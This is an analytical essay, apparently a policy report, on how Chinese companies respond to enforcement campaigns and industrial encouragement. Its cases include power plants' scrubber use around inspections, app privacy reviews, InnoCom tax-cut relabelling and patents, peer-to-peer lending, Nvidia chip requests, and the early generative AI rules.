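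City leaders, in turn, compete for promotion. According to *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, their superiors give economic growth more weight than other results when evaluating them. Environmental targets also count, because under a "one-vote veto" missing a mandatory target can cancel out an official's other achievements. But *Effect of government's environmental attention on corporate philanthropy* points out that this gives local governments little reason to do more than the minimum.

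Shen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a local government wanted to attract Laoganma, the maker of a very popular sauce and a large taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. The government took over responsibility for the firm's pollution, paid for the controls and signed a contract restricting the environment bureau's enforcement. The company had a written promise of leniency, so it did not have to guess how strict its regulator was. When a central team arrived in April 2017, it received 19 complaints about the firm's greasy fumes in three days. After central and local officials repeatedly summoned the company, it reportedly solved the problem by adopting new technology and moving its factory.

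### What the power plants did

Karplus and Wu studied sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas released by burning coal, around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. For each plant they used hourly readings from the nearest public air monitor between May 2014 and May 2018. Inspectors reached different provinces at different times, and the ministry chose the order largely for reasons other than pollution, such as regional balance. Karplus and Wu could therefore compare the change in sulphur dioxide in inspected cities with the change over the same weeks in cities without inspections. They gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in ownership, age and earlier pollution.

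In the final published version of the study, sulphur dioxide near plants in inspected cities was on average 25 to 52% lower during the one-month inspections than in cities still awaiting one. It reverted by 54 to 62% after the inspectors left, which probably means that a little over half of the improvement disappeared. In the 2019 draft, the drop was 25 to 27%, and no improvement remained 24 to 36 weeks after the inspection.

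The rebound suggests that plants had polluted because managers had too little reason to stop, even though they knew how. If they had lacked the knowledge, they would have learned during the inspection and kept pollution down. About 80% of the plants already had a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. Karplus and Wu (2020), in a later draft, cite an estimate that running one costs a generator about a quarter of its profit margin. Sulphur dioxide is invisible and regulators cannot easily tell when a scrubber is off, so a manager could switch it on for the inspectors and off again afterwards.

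Plants also cut output. Karplus and Wu had no direct record of electricity production, so they estimated it from emissions of nitrogen oxides, which rise with output, at plants without equipment to remove them. By this measure, plants produced 3 to 7% less while the inspectors were present and 3 to 6% more than usual for nearly six months afterwards. They could make up the lost output later because they worked to annual production schedules. The cut accounts for only a small part of the fall in sulphur dioxide. The published version attributes most of the change to scrubbers and adds that plants owned by local governments may have reduced output after the inspections.

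State-owned plants that answered to the provincial or national government cut pollution about as much as other plants during the inspections, but their pollution rebounded faster in the first three months or so afterwards. These plants outrank the city's environment bureau, which has trouble punishing them. Karplus and Wu suggest that managers of these plants were confident they would escape punishment once the central team had left, while managers of city-owned plants were less sure whether local enforcement had become stricter. Plant size did not fully explain the difference.

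As an invented example of the decision rule, suppose running the scrubber costs 1 million yuan a month and the penalty for leaving it off is 10 million. During the inspection, both managers put the monthly chance of a penalty at 50%, so the expected penalty is 5 million and both run the scrubber. After the team leaves, the manager of the centrally owned plant thinks the chance is 2%, which makes the expected penalty 0.2 million, and switches the scrubber off. The manager of the city-owned plant thinks the chance might still be 15%, which makes the expected penalty 1.5 million, and keeps the scrubber on until enough months without enforcement have brought the estimate below 10%.

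Karplus and Wu inferred these beliefs from pollution readings. The only question they asked people at the plants was when they had heard about the inspection. Their results differ from those in *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*, which reports that the inspections reduced fine particles and carbon monoxide but had no significant effect on sulphur dioxide. That study looked at air quality in general, while Karplus and Wu used the monitors closest to power plants, where a change in the plants' pollution should be easier to detect.

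### When tariffs threatened growth

In 2018, soon after the first round of inspections ended, the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods, from an average of 2.7% in January 2018 to 13.8% in December 2019. *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?* (Du and Li, 2023) used the tariffs to study what local governments do when growth is in danger. It measured each city's exposure by the goods the city exported in 2015. After July 2018, sulphur dioxide rose by 10.3% and fine particles by 7.1% in the most exposed quarter of cities, relative to cities with low exposure.

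The increase in pollution is surprising because tariffs reduce demand for a city's goods, which should reduce pollution. The increase was concentrated between sunset and sunrise, when people are less likely to notice smoke. Readings from factory chimneys showed that firms in exposed cities polluted more whether or not the tariffs applied to their own industry. If struggling exporters had been polluting more to save money, the increase should have been concentrated in the industries that the tariffs hit. The citywide increase suggests that city governments were responsible.

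In a later version, Du and Li (2025) report that environment bureaus in the more exposed cities carried out fewer inspections and imposed smaller fines. Those cities' annual government reports put less emphasis on the environment. Pollution rose less where the city's Communist Party secretary was a native of the area or older. Du and Li suggest that natives care more about the city's long-term future and that older officials have less hope of promotion.

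Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that local governments eased enforcement, though Du and Li call their evidence on officials' motives suggestive. Another possible explanation is that factories were busier than the tariffs alone would imply. In the 2023 version of the paper, Chinese firms' increased sales to other countries almost made up for the lost American sales. But higher output would not explain the smaller fines or the rise in emission intensity.

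The study only partly supports the hypothesis that promotion weakens compliance. No city announced that it was relaxing its rules, but enforcement itself changed. Du and Li did not measure what factory managers believed. They describe lenient enforcement as a special form of industrial policy that works like a subsidy, and this subsidy is worth most to the firms that break the rules. A manager who noticed fewer inspections and polluted more was judging p correctly. The results do not show that the same manager would have polluted more after hearing a speech about growth if inspections had continued as before.

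### What app engineers expected

*Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of what people inside companies expected. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, working with the CAC and two other agencies, launched campaigns against privacy violations in mobile apps in October 2019, August 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. Each began with an administrative notice listing the practices that companies had to correct. Agencies then tested apps already on the market, while app stores had to check new ones. By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000, about one in a thousand.

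In the autumn of 2023, Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on compliance during the campaigns. They were developers, technical leads, testers and security engineers in ten cities, at companies with between 20 and 200,000 employees. Most came from online groups devoted to app privacy compliance, so they probably took the subject more seriously than the average engineer. They were not the executives who decide budgets. Jing and colleagues suspect some self-censorship, since the engineers criticised app stores and their own employers but never the central government. Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, partly funded the study.

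The engineers expected regulators to concentrate on apps with many users. They said government reviews took place every month or two and usually targeted these apps. They also believed that app stores used automated checks for most apps but added manual tests for famous ones such as Didi, the ride-hailing service, and Meituan, the food-delivery service. Manual testers can find violations that appear only after a user has tapped through several screens. Jing and colleagues did not check these accounts with the stores, but expectations of enforcement depend on what engineers believe. An engineer at a little-known app therefore had reason to set p much lower than an engineer at Didi would.

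The engineers also knew which violations the tests could detect. The stores' tools easily spotted an app reading a phone's identification number, because apps request it through a fixed set of system commands. The tools were poor at recognising personal details such as family information, which one engineer considered far more sensitive. A company that fixed only what the tools could find would pass the review while neglecting the more sensitive data, as the selective-compliance hypothesis predicts.

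When a government review found a violation, the agency named the app in a public bulletin and typically gave the company five working days to fix the problem. An app that failed a second review could be removed from app stores. Companies stopped collecting unnecessary data, changed the timing of permission requests and pressed outside suppliers to fix their software components. Several engineers said their employers reduced the pay or performance ratings of staff whose code had caused a violation.

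News of violations also spread between companies. Engineers described their own violations and fixes in the online groups, where others with the same problem could copy them, and some employers used past cases in staff training. This general deterrence depended on companies hearing about each other's cases, so the French regulator's mostly unpublished notices about cookies could not have had the same effect.

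Some changes outlasted the individual reviews. Six engineers thought fewer apps now invaded privacy, and seven said they tried to collect only the data their apps needed. Six described companies that involved two or more departments in privacy work during development, and companies, especially larger ones, often tested apps before submitting them. One engineer recalled that developers at first resisted the extra work but later accepted it.

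Other changes lasted only as long as the review. A security tester called compliance "time-bounded" because an app that passed could break the rules after its next update. Many updates reached users without going through the stores again. Another engineer said that most companies kept some settings on a remote server, switched off intrusive functions during the review and switched them back on after approval. "Most" is one person's estimate, but the practice closely resembles the power plants' use of scrubbers. Three engineers also described a clear example of symbolic compliance, in which companies kept collecting unnecessary data and added a plausible justification to their privacy policies, which stores generally accepted.

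Measurements of the apps are similarly mixed. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps from early 2020 and late 2021. Many more of the later versions asked for consent, and fewer collected data without it. But users who refused often had to leave the app, and many apps still contained tracking software. China also adopted its main privacy law in 2021, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the law.

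### Why some campaigns last

A campaign's effect fades when the only authority that companies fear leaves and the companies can easily undo their changes. It lasts longer when companies expect inspectors to return without warning, when someone with power over them keeps checking, or when managers remain personally liable.

When the environmental inspections began, it was unclear whether they would be repeated, so plants had a reason to wait them out. The central government did not announce that it would repeat them until the end of the first round, in late 2017. Teams returned to some provinces in 2018 to check on progress, and a second full round ran from 2019 to 2022.

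Shen and colleagues argue that this expectation made the effect last. They examined 16,870 yearly records of firms in six polluting industries from 2014 to 2018, using data from chimney monitors. Before the inspections, firms that produced a larger share of their city's industrial output broke pollution limits more often, which fits the idea that cities protected their most valuable companies. That pattern disappeared in 2017 and 2018, and the result held when they excluded 2016 and 2017, the years of the inspections.

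This result may be compatible with Karplus and Wu's. Shen and colleagues show that important firms no longer broke the limits more often than other firms, but they do not show that every firm complied. They also counted violations over a whole year, while Karplus and Wu tracked weekly pollution, which can rise without exceeding a legal limit. Because every province had an inspection, Shen and colleagues had no uninspected group for comparison in the later years. Stricter national emission standards were also taking effect at the time and could explain part of the change. In their 2019 draft, Karplus and Wu found that sulphur dioxide near the plants was at least 10% lower in each year from 2016 to 2018 than in 2015, but concluded that the inspections had not contributed to this long-run decline.

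Repeated inspections can also become less effective. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, found that the 2018 return visits had less effect than the first ones, as plants revised their beliefs about how serious the campaign was. But direct central attention to plants that outranked the city government may have prolonged the effect. The second round took this approach, inspecting two centrally owned companies directly. Even so, in February 2023 the environment minister made a surprise visit to Henan province and found several state-owned energy and steel companies breaking pollution rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection* (2023).

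Surprise matters because companies prepare for inspections that they can predict. The environmental teams were modelled on those of Xi Jinping's anticorruption campaign. According to *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026), one of that campaign's officials warned that any visible pattern in the inspections would lead the officials being inspected to falsify records and cover up. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment outside China on enforcing a ban on selling hake, a type of fish. Unpredictable visits reduced sales of fresh hake more than twice as much as visits on a predictable schedule, whose effect could have been due to chance.

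The app campaigns had more lasting effects than the factory inspections did. App stores kept reviewing every new app between campaigns, and once a company has built privacy checks into its development process, removing them takes more effort than turning off a scrubber. The remote switch gets around both the reviews and the internal checks, but only if nobody checks the app after approval. Since May 2025 the CAC has required companies to undergo regular audits of how they protect personal information, as well as audits prompted by particular problems. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) describes these audits as a routine form of enforcement that increases the perceived chance of detection.

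Personal liability can keep up the pressure without inspectors. In 2016 China's State Council told governments at every level to hold executives of state-owned companies responsible for life for major decisions that broke the rules. Penalties include pay cuts, dismissal and bans from the industry, and they can apply to executives who have already left their posts. Provinces and cities adopted the system at different times. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2025) uses this variation to compare companies before and after the system applied to them with companies not yet covered. The data are 6,718 yearly observations of listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021.

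The system reduced the probability that a state-owned company committed a recorded environmental violation in a given year by 2.81 percentage points, a large drop against a full-sample average of 4.8%. The system had no clear effect in the year of adoption, but an effect appeared the following year and then grew, the reverse of what happened at the power plants. Companies under the system also improved their internal controls, invested more in environmental protection and applied for more environmental patents, although the evidence on internal controls is statistically weak.

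Liu and colleagues could not show that fear of personal punishment caused the improvement, because the rules mainly concern bad investments and losses of state assets, and the researchers did not interview executives. They also counted only violations that environment bureaus had disclosed. Local bureaus have trouble punishing state-owned companies that outrank them, so the real number of violations may have fallen by more or less than the records suggest.

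## Chinese industrial encouragement: research subsidies, online lending and Nvidia chips

The campaigns against polluting power plants and intrusive apps used punishment to enforce commands. Most Chinese industrial policy is gentler. A government names an industry it wants to grow and offers money, land or easier approvals to companies that join in, but companies can legally ignore the offer. Companies have reacted to such messages in very different ways. Manufacturers relabelled office costs as research to qualify for a tax cut. Online lenders multiplied until they owed investors more than 800 billion yuan. Internet companies seem to have given up certain American chips because of an unpublished instruction.

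### Permission, prohibition and vagueness

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang sorts directives from China's central leadership into three types. Black directives clearly state what officials can and should do, and red directives clearly state what they cannot do. Grey directives do neither, because their wording is vague or because they expressly invite local experiments.

In Ang's terms, Chinese directives on rural industry went from grey (ambiguous) to black (clearly supportive). In 1979 the State Council told local governments to explore village-run enterprises "according to local conditions", without endorsing or forbidding them. The enterprises did unexpectedly well, and in 1984 a second directive clearly endorsed them, after which their number jumped across the country. Ang's example of a red directive, which sets a clear prohibition, is a 2011 decision that capped national water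 consumption at 670 billion cubic metres a year, with quotas for regions and industries and punishment for exceeding them.

Ang classified 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 by counting 184 words and phrases. Routine notices made up 43% of them. Another 20% were black, meaning they clearly allowed something, 14% were red, meaning they clearly forbade something, and 23% were grey, meaning they were vague about what was allowed. Clear directives therefore outnumbered vague ones overall, but in new industries such as e-commerce, ride-hailing and AI, 59% were grey, the highest share in any field. Between 2012 and 2017 the grey share in new industries was 71%, and none of the directives was red. In banking and securities, 27% of directives over the whole period were red.

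Ang's method gives each directive a single colour, although one directive can both encourage and warn. When the State Council approved a cross-border e-commerce zone in Hangzhou, it told the province to support bold exploration and, in the same passage, to control the risks of the trial. The method classes that approval as grey.

Directives also instruct officials, so a company has to infer from them how those officials will treat it. A red directive should lead it to expect more enforcement, and a black one should lead it to expect less against the activity it endorses. A grey one is mainly a sign that the leadership has not decided, so today's leniency may not last.

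### Support from cities, regulation from the centre

Companies hear more from provinces and cities than from Beijing. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used large language models to read 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They identified about 768,000 as industrial policies, meaning measures that favour particular industries or activities to change the long-term structure of the economy. The central government issued 13.2% of these, provinces 44.8% and cities 38.5%.

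About 69.6% of the policies supported the industry they targeted, 28.9% regulated it (for example, by setting standards or enforcing environmental and safety rules) and 1.5% tried to shrink it. Regulatory policies made up 40.4% of central policies and 24.2% of city policies. A company therefore gets its most encouraging messages from the city government, which often controlled the environment bureau's budget in the pollution cases. These shares don't measure how much force each policy had, and one national standard may matter more to a company than many city plans.

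Subsidies are the most common tool, appearing in 41% of the policies. Cities and provinces also offer tax breaks, cheap land, training, public investment funds and government purchases, usually in combination. Many policies restrict who can benefit, most often by location or size, and sometimes by age, ownership, research spending or patents. Fang and colleagues do not list a good safety record among the main conditions. If their list is representative, most Chinese industrial support has a q of zero for safety duties in the decision rule, so the money gives companies no extra reason to obey them. Safety conditions could still fall under the catch-all category for other requirements, or appear in separate laws that disqualify offenders.

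Firms in targeted industries received more subsidies, tax deductions and finance, and more new firms entered those industries in response, although the link with productivity was weak and mixed. In a revised version of the study, Fang and colleagues identify 2013 as a turning point, after which central policies became broader and stronger and local governments followed them more closely. Since then, companies have had more reason to expect their city governments to act on messages from Beijing.

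### Relabelled research

China's largest incentive for industrial innovation, the voluntary InnoCom programme, cuts a company's corporate tax rate from 25% to 15%. Since 2008 a company has had to spend a minimum share of its revenue on research and development to qualify. The minimum is 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales up to 200 million and 3% for larger ones. Applicants must also employ enough graduates and earn most of their revenue from high-tech products.

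The threshold makes the last few million yuan of research very valuable. An invented company with sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 80 million and research spending of 25 million is 5 million short of it. Taxed at 25%, the company keeps 60 million. If it spends another 5 million on research, its profit falls to 75 million, but it qualifies for the 15% rate and keeps 63.75 million. If it instead relabels 5 million of ordinary office costs as research, its profit stays at 80 million and it keeps 68 million. Relabelling therefore pays 4.25 million more than real research, unless the company expects the research to earn that much later or expects a similar loss from being caught.

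*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence of both responses in company tax returns. Companies clustered just above the thresholds. The programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by an estimated 25% among large companies, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the same thresholds. Chinese accounts list research as a type of administrative expense, so a company can move costs from one line to the other in a way an auditor may struggle to notice. Inventing purchases is harder, because the tax authority keeps invoices from both sides of a sale.

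Chen and colleagues fitted a model of company behaviour to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending on average. The share was 4.3% for a company near the bottom of the range and 42.3% for one near the top. An earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), estimated that relabelling made up 30% of the increase in reported spending. Companies with few promising research projects relabelled most, as one would expect from the invented example.

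These estimates are inferred from accounting patterns, not from admissions by managers. Some companies may actually have cut their office costs. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, the estimated cost of relabelling to companies rose slightly and the other estimates barely changed.

Much of the response was real. The median company that met the threshold because of the tax cut raised its true research spending by 16.4%. But about 64% of the large companies within reach of the threshold stayed below it, as one would expect when companies are free to decline an offer.

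Applicants must undergo a special audit, so companies can expect some enforcement. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can work better than a research credit open to everyone, because inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that apply. A universal credit would spread the same inspectors across more companies and make relabelling less risky. The incentive came with a rule that companies could break, and how many did so depended partly on how closely inspectors checked.

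### Six patents

InnoCom also rewards patents, and companies could meet its formal requirements without lying. In *Losses from Trade*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) obtained the scores that officials gave to applicants in one large city. An applicant needs 70 of the 100 available points, and up to 30 of the 100 depend on its recent patents and other intellectual property. It gets the top grade in that category with one invention patent or six lesser ones, such as patents for designs, and a seventh does not raise the grade.

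Officials counted the patents without assessing their quality. Patents that other inventors later cited, or that owners later paid to renew, earned no more points than the rest, and patents bought from someone else counted as much as a company's own. After 2008, when the government tied the tax cut to the count, companies that had held fewer than six patents added the most, and the quality of their patents fell the most. Trade in patents rose by 18% a year above its earlier level, and agents advertised that they would find extra patents for an application. Companies outside the programme had a new reason to produce weak patents, because they could sell them to applicants.

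Wei and colleagues estimated the resulting loss to society at more than 2 billion yuan a year in that city, or 59% of what the tax cut cost the government. *Mild Government Failure* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a later version, estimates the programme's return at minus 19.7%, or plus 7.8% if officials could tell good patents from bad. Both figures depend on a model, but the finding about the scores comes directly from the officials' records.

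Government targets for the number of patents had a similar effect. China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021), a co-author's summary of a study in *Nature Biotechnology*, reports that applications bunch at the end of the calendar year and that patents filed then receive fewer citations than those filed in other months. The gap widened after 2000, when the state began to include patenting in its plans. In January 2021 the central government decided to stop subsidising patent applications.

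Targets may not be the root cause. In *Year-End Rush and Career Tournament*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025) found the same year-end rush in patent filings in Chinese cities before any target existed, and in cities that had comfortably passed theirs. The lower a city ranked within its province by September, the more it filed in November and December. They attribute this to officials competing for promotion, which targets only made worse. Patent agencies handled a larger share of filings in those two months, the only months when agency filings were of lower quality than others. One agency sent one of the researchers an advertisement offering a bulk discount for the year-end rush.

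Filing weak patents was a form of symbolic compliance, but it served the officials it was meant to satisfy, whereas an employer's hollow anti-discrimination policy deceives or at least disappoints its regulator. A company that filed six weak patents in December gave city officials what they needed for their own evaluation, so the officials who had passed on the encouragement had little reason to object.

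### Peer-to-peer lending, 2012 to 2020

A peer-to-peer lending platform is a website that matches individual lenders with people or small businesses that want to borrow money. Chinese platforms developed largely outside the rules for banks. Their number rose from about 200 in 2012 to more than 3,700 in 2015, according to the online magazine Sixth Tone.

The state's first comments mixed encouragement with warnings. The central bank's report on 2013 counted over 350 platforms and called them useful to the economy. According to Wang's *Internet finance* (2014), it also warned that some internet finance businesses had entered a legal grey zone and that others were raising funds illegally. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang promised in his annual work report to promote the "healthy development" of internet finance, which no such report had mentioned before (Equipo Nizkor, *China to promote healthy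 development of Internet finance*, 2014). In April 2015 Zhu (2015), a researcher at a State Council think tank, listed growing support from local governments among the industry's features. *The rise of peer-to-peer lending*, by the accountancy body ACCA, describes the official stance in the central bank's words as "moderately loose regulatory policies".

In July 2015 the central bank and nine other ministries issued guidelines on promoting the healthy development of internet finance. Detailed rules for lending platforms came only in August 2016, nine months after the number of platforms had peaked. Ding, Kavuri and Milne (2020), in *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*, describe the industry's business models as often fraudulent and report that lending grew sixtyfold between 2013 and 2017.

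The government began a clean-up of online lending in early 2016. According to banking regulator figures cited by Caixin (2019), a Chinese business news outlet, the number of working platforms fell from more than 3,600 in November 2015 to 427 in October 2019. More than 2,000 failed in that time. But outstanding loans kept rising for almost two years after the clean-up began, reaching 1.3 trillion yuan in late 2017, then fell to 590 billion by October 2019.

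China Banking News reported that the number of online lending platforms fell from 29 at the end of June 2020 to 15 at the end of August, six in mid-October and three at the start of November. None remained by mid-November, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). The official who announced this put the earlier peak at about 5,000, which is higher than the regulator's count for 2015, probably because it includes platforms that had already stopped operating.

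At its height the online lending industry had 50 million investors, and in August 2020 they were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about 115 billion dollars (Caixin, 2020). Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reports that just over 80 billion yuan in assets, about a tenth of that sum, had been recovered by February 2021.

### Did platforms take encouragement for permission?

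The timing fits, since the number of platforms grew about tenfold between the end of 2013 and November 2015, the period of the premier's speech and the guidelines. Ang's figures help explain how an operator could have reasoned. The central government issued no red directives on new industries in those years, while finance had long been one of the fields with the most. A company that took deposits like a bank therefore had an obvious reason to call itself an internet business, and the official phrase "internet finance" made that description respectable.

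But the evidence for this reading is indirect, consisting of platform counts and official statements rather than testimony from operators about what they believed. The industry was growing before the speech. Small businesses wanted loans that banks would not give them, and savers wanted better returns than banks paid. The absence of binding rules would have drawn in companies even if ministers had said nothing. Operators who set out to steal did not need permission, and would have cared about the speech only if it helped them find victims.

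That last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because government promotion reaches customers as well as companies. An investor who heard the premier praise internet finance may have thought that the state backed the platforms, and so lent to companies that nobody had checked. If so, encouragement raised the profit from breaking the law without changing anyone's estimate of the penalty. In the decision rule, this would be a higher c, since a company that complied would give up more money.

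The case therefore offers only loose support for the hypothesis that promotion weakens compliance. It does show that the effects of a vague endorsement are hard to undo, even if the endorsement itself is easy to withdraw. By the time the regulator had written detailed rules, thousands of platforms and millions of lenders had acted on the earlier message.

### Nvidia chips: requests from Beijing

A government can also promote an industry by asking companies not to buy from foreign competitors. Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers prefer, has sold China weaker chips designed to comply with US export limits. One of these, the H20, returned to the market in the summer of 2025 after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on its sale.

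Beijing then discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, by either state enterprises or private companies. They did not impose a general ban, so a company could still buy H20s for its own commercial products, but doing so would displease the state.

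A month later, the CAC took a harder line. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported on 17 September that the regulator had told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel existing orders. Nvidia had designed the chip, a workstation processor that can also be used for AI, to avoid triggering the US limits. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands.

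In January 2026, orders for the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, went on hold while Beijing considered whether and on what terms to let companies buy it. The orders were paused, not cancelled, which suggests that the companies still wanted the chip.

In all three episodes the news came from journalists' sources. Bloomberg's informants asked for anonymity because the decision on the RTX Pro 6000D was not public. A company cannot easily challenge an unpublished instruction or look up the penalty for ignoring it. The reports are good evidence of what the authorities asked for, but weaker evidence of how many orders companies cancelled, and they do not show what managers feared.

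### Nvidia chips: rules from Washington

By December 2026 the same companies were cutting back on Nvidia for another reason. In November the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, most of them in South-East Asia. Renting computing power in those data centres had become an important way round US limits on chip exports to mainland China.

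ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a republished Reuters report of 2 December, cites four people familiar with the companies' plans. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas. It was redirecting part of that money, as was TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The likely beneficiaries include Huawei, the Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's own chip businesses.

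The size of these budgets helps separate Beijing's influence from Washington's. More than a year after Beijing's first notices, the companies still planned to spend tens of billions of yuan on Nvidia chips. Beijing's requests had not persuaded them that domestic chips were as good, and it was a rule from Washington that led them to move the money.

In August and September 2025, by contrast, American policy allowed the H20, and Nvidia had built the RTX Pro 6000D to comply with it. Export limits did not stop any company that gave up those two chips, though some may have found the chips disappointing anyway. It is harder to say whether the American or Chinese government caused the H200 pause, because both were setting conditions for the sale at the time.

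American and Chinese pressure can also reinforce each other. A company that expects Washington to cut off its chip supply has a commercial reason to do what Beijing asks, and would look obedient even if Beijing's request had no influence on its decision. Huawei was already Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026, but public information does not show how much of that business came from patriotism, official pressure or fear of further American restrictions.

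Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the American rule "sets everyone back in China". The AI developer Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Switching to Chinese chips is slow because domestic chipmakers cannot meet demand. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has struggled to expand, and its Taiwanese rival TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Tencent's total spending is expected to fall in 2027.

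According to ChinaTechNews, the companies had not decided how much money to move because they were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the rule. This is unusually direct evidence that expectations about enforcement affect company decisions, although the sources are unnamed and the law is a foreign government's.

### What gives a request its force

The specificity of each message explains the differences better than the sender's rank. The premier stood far above the CAC, but his call for the "healthy development" of internet finance asked platforms for nothing in particular. Lenders could easily take it as permission, since any conduct short of a proven crime could pass for healthy. The CAC told companies to cancel their orders for a named chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, so each company knew exactly what would count as refusal.

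Companies padded their figures under the InnoCom rules even though those rules were as exact as any tax rule. Officials could see how many patents a company had but not how valuable they were, and they could see its research total but not easily what it was made up of. Companies therefore supplied the numbers that officials could see. A large chip order, by contrast, is difficult to disguise because the chips have to cross a border, only a few suppliers sell them, and a regulator can ask Alibaba what it has bought.

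The pattern of Nvidia spending may show the same thing. By 2026 much of the planned spending was overseas, on hardware that never entered China and that Chinese officials would have found harder to count. But the companies had gone abroad mainly to escape American limits. The requests reported in 2025 concerned particular chips, so it is unclear whether Beijing ever objected to renting hardware abroad.

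The third factor is the sender's other power over the company. A company that turns down InnoCom loses only a tax cut. Local governments that supported lending platforms wanted growth and had little to gain by punishing the companies that supplied it. The CAC, by contrast, oversees much of the everyday business of the companies it instructed. The H20 notices probably mattered more to companies that sell to the state.

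In the decision rule, the penalty for ignoring such a request is whatever the sender could do to the company in their other dealings. Suppose a company would save 50 million yuan by buying a foreign chip instead of a domestic one, and the law sets no fine for buying it. If the company sees a 5% chance that an annoyed regulator would hold up a product and cost it 2 billion yuan, the expected loss is 100 million yuan, so it cancels the order. A small lending platform or parts manufacturer with no other business before that regulator would not face this loss and could ignore the same request.

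This account fits the three cases, but it was built from them, and none of the sources measured how much power companies thought each sender had. It could be tested, because it predicts that when a Chinese agency makes a request without legal force, companies that depend on that agency for approvals will comply more than similar companies that do not, and that the difference will be largest where the agency can see the result.

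## China's generative AI rules and the AI Plus programme

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually needs approval from the CAC, the agency that told Alibaba to cancel its Nvidia orders. The country's strictest internet regulator therefore controls entry to an industry the government badly wants to grow. AI companies have had to weigh these two facts against what happened to the internet platforms, which the government had also favoured.

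### The platforms' experience

Zhang describes the years before 2020 as lenient. The central government supported consumer internet companies, antitrust officials rarely challenged their mergers, and penalties were too light to deter anyone. Companies and investors also drew conclusions from what lawmakers left out. Almost all Chinese technology firms had raised foreign money through offshore companies with contractual claims on the firms' profits, which arguably defied the spirit of a ban on foreign investment in the internet sector. A 2015 draft law proposed stricter controls on the practice, but the final 2019 law did not mention it, and many investors took the omission as permission. A 2017 draft e-commerce law had eight provisions on data protection. After heavy lobbying by technology firms, lawmakers removed most of them.

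The reversal took about a week. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the authorities suspended Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the biggest share offering in history. Soon afterwards the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for platforms. Neither document was binding yet, but Zhang argues that the whole bureaucracy learned from them what the leadership now wanted. Regulators of banking, data security and education joined in, and the campaign spread to online shopping, ride-hailing and private tutoring. Between 2020 and 2022 the campaign cut the market value of China's large technology firms by more than 1 trillion dollars.

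After that, a company had to estimate the chance of another reversal as well as the strictness of today's regulator. Take again the company that would pay 2 million dollars to comply and risks a fine of 20 million. Suppose that a violation leads to a fine with chance 0.02 in a lenient year and 0.5 in a crackdown, and that the company puts the chance of a crackdown at h. Then

p = 0.02 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × h,

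and the company complies as long as h is above one in six. If h is 0.25, the expected fine is 2.8 million. If the government persuades the company that h is only 0.1, the expected fine drops to 1.36 million and the company stops complying. Any government that reassures investors after a crackdown runs this risk, because the fear that keeps investors away also keeps some companies obedient.

### The April draft and the July text

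The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. Zhang compares the two versions and identifies the main differences.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Services not offered to the public | No clear exemption | Exempt, which covers much use by businesses and universities |
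| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Training data | Must be true, accurate and objective | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Provider must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Misconduct by users | Provider must suspend or end the service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | Only illegal acts count, and a warning or limited functions may be enough |
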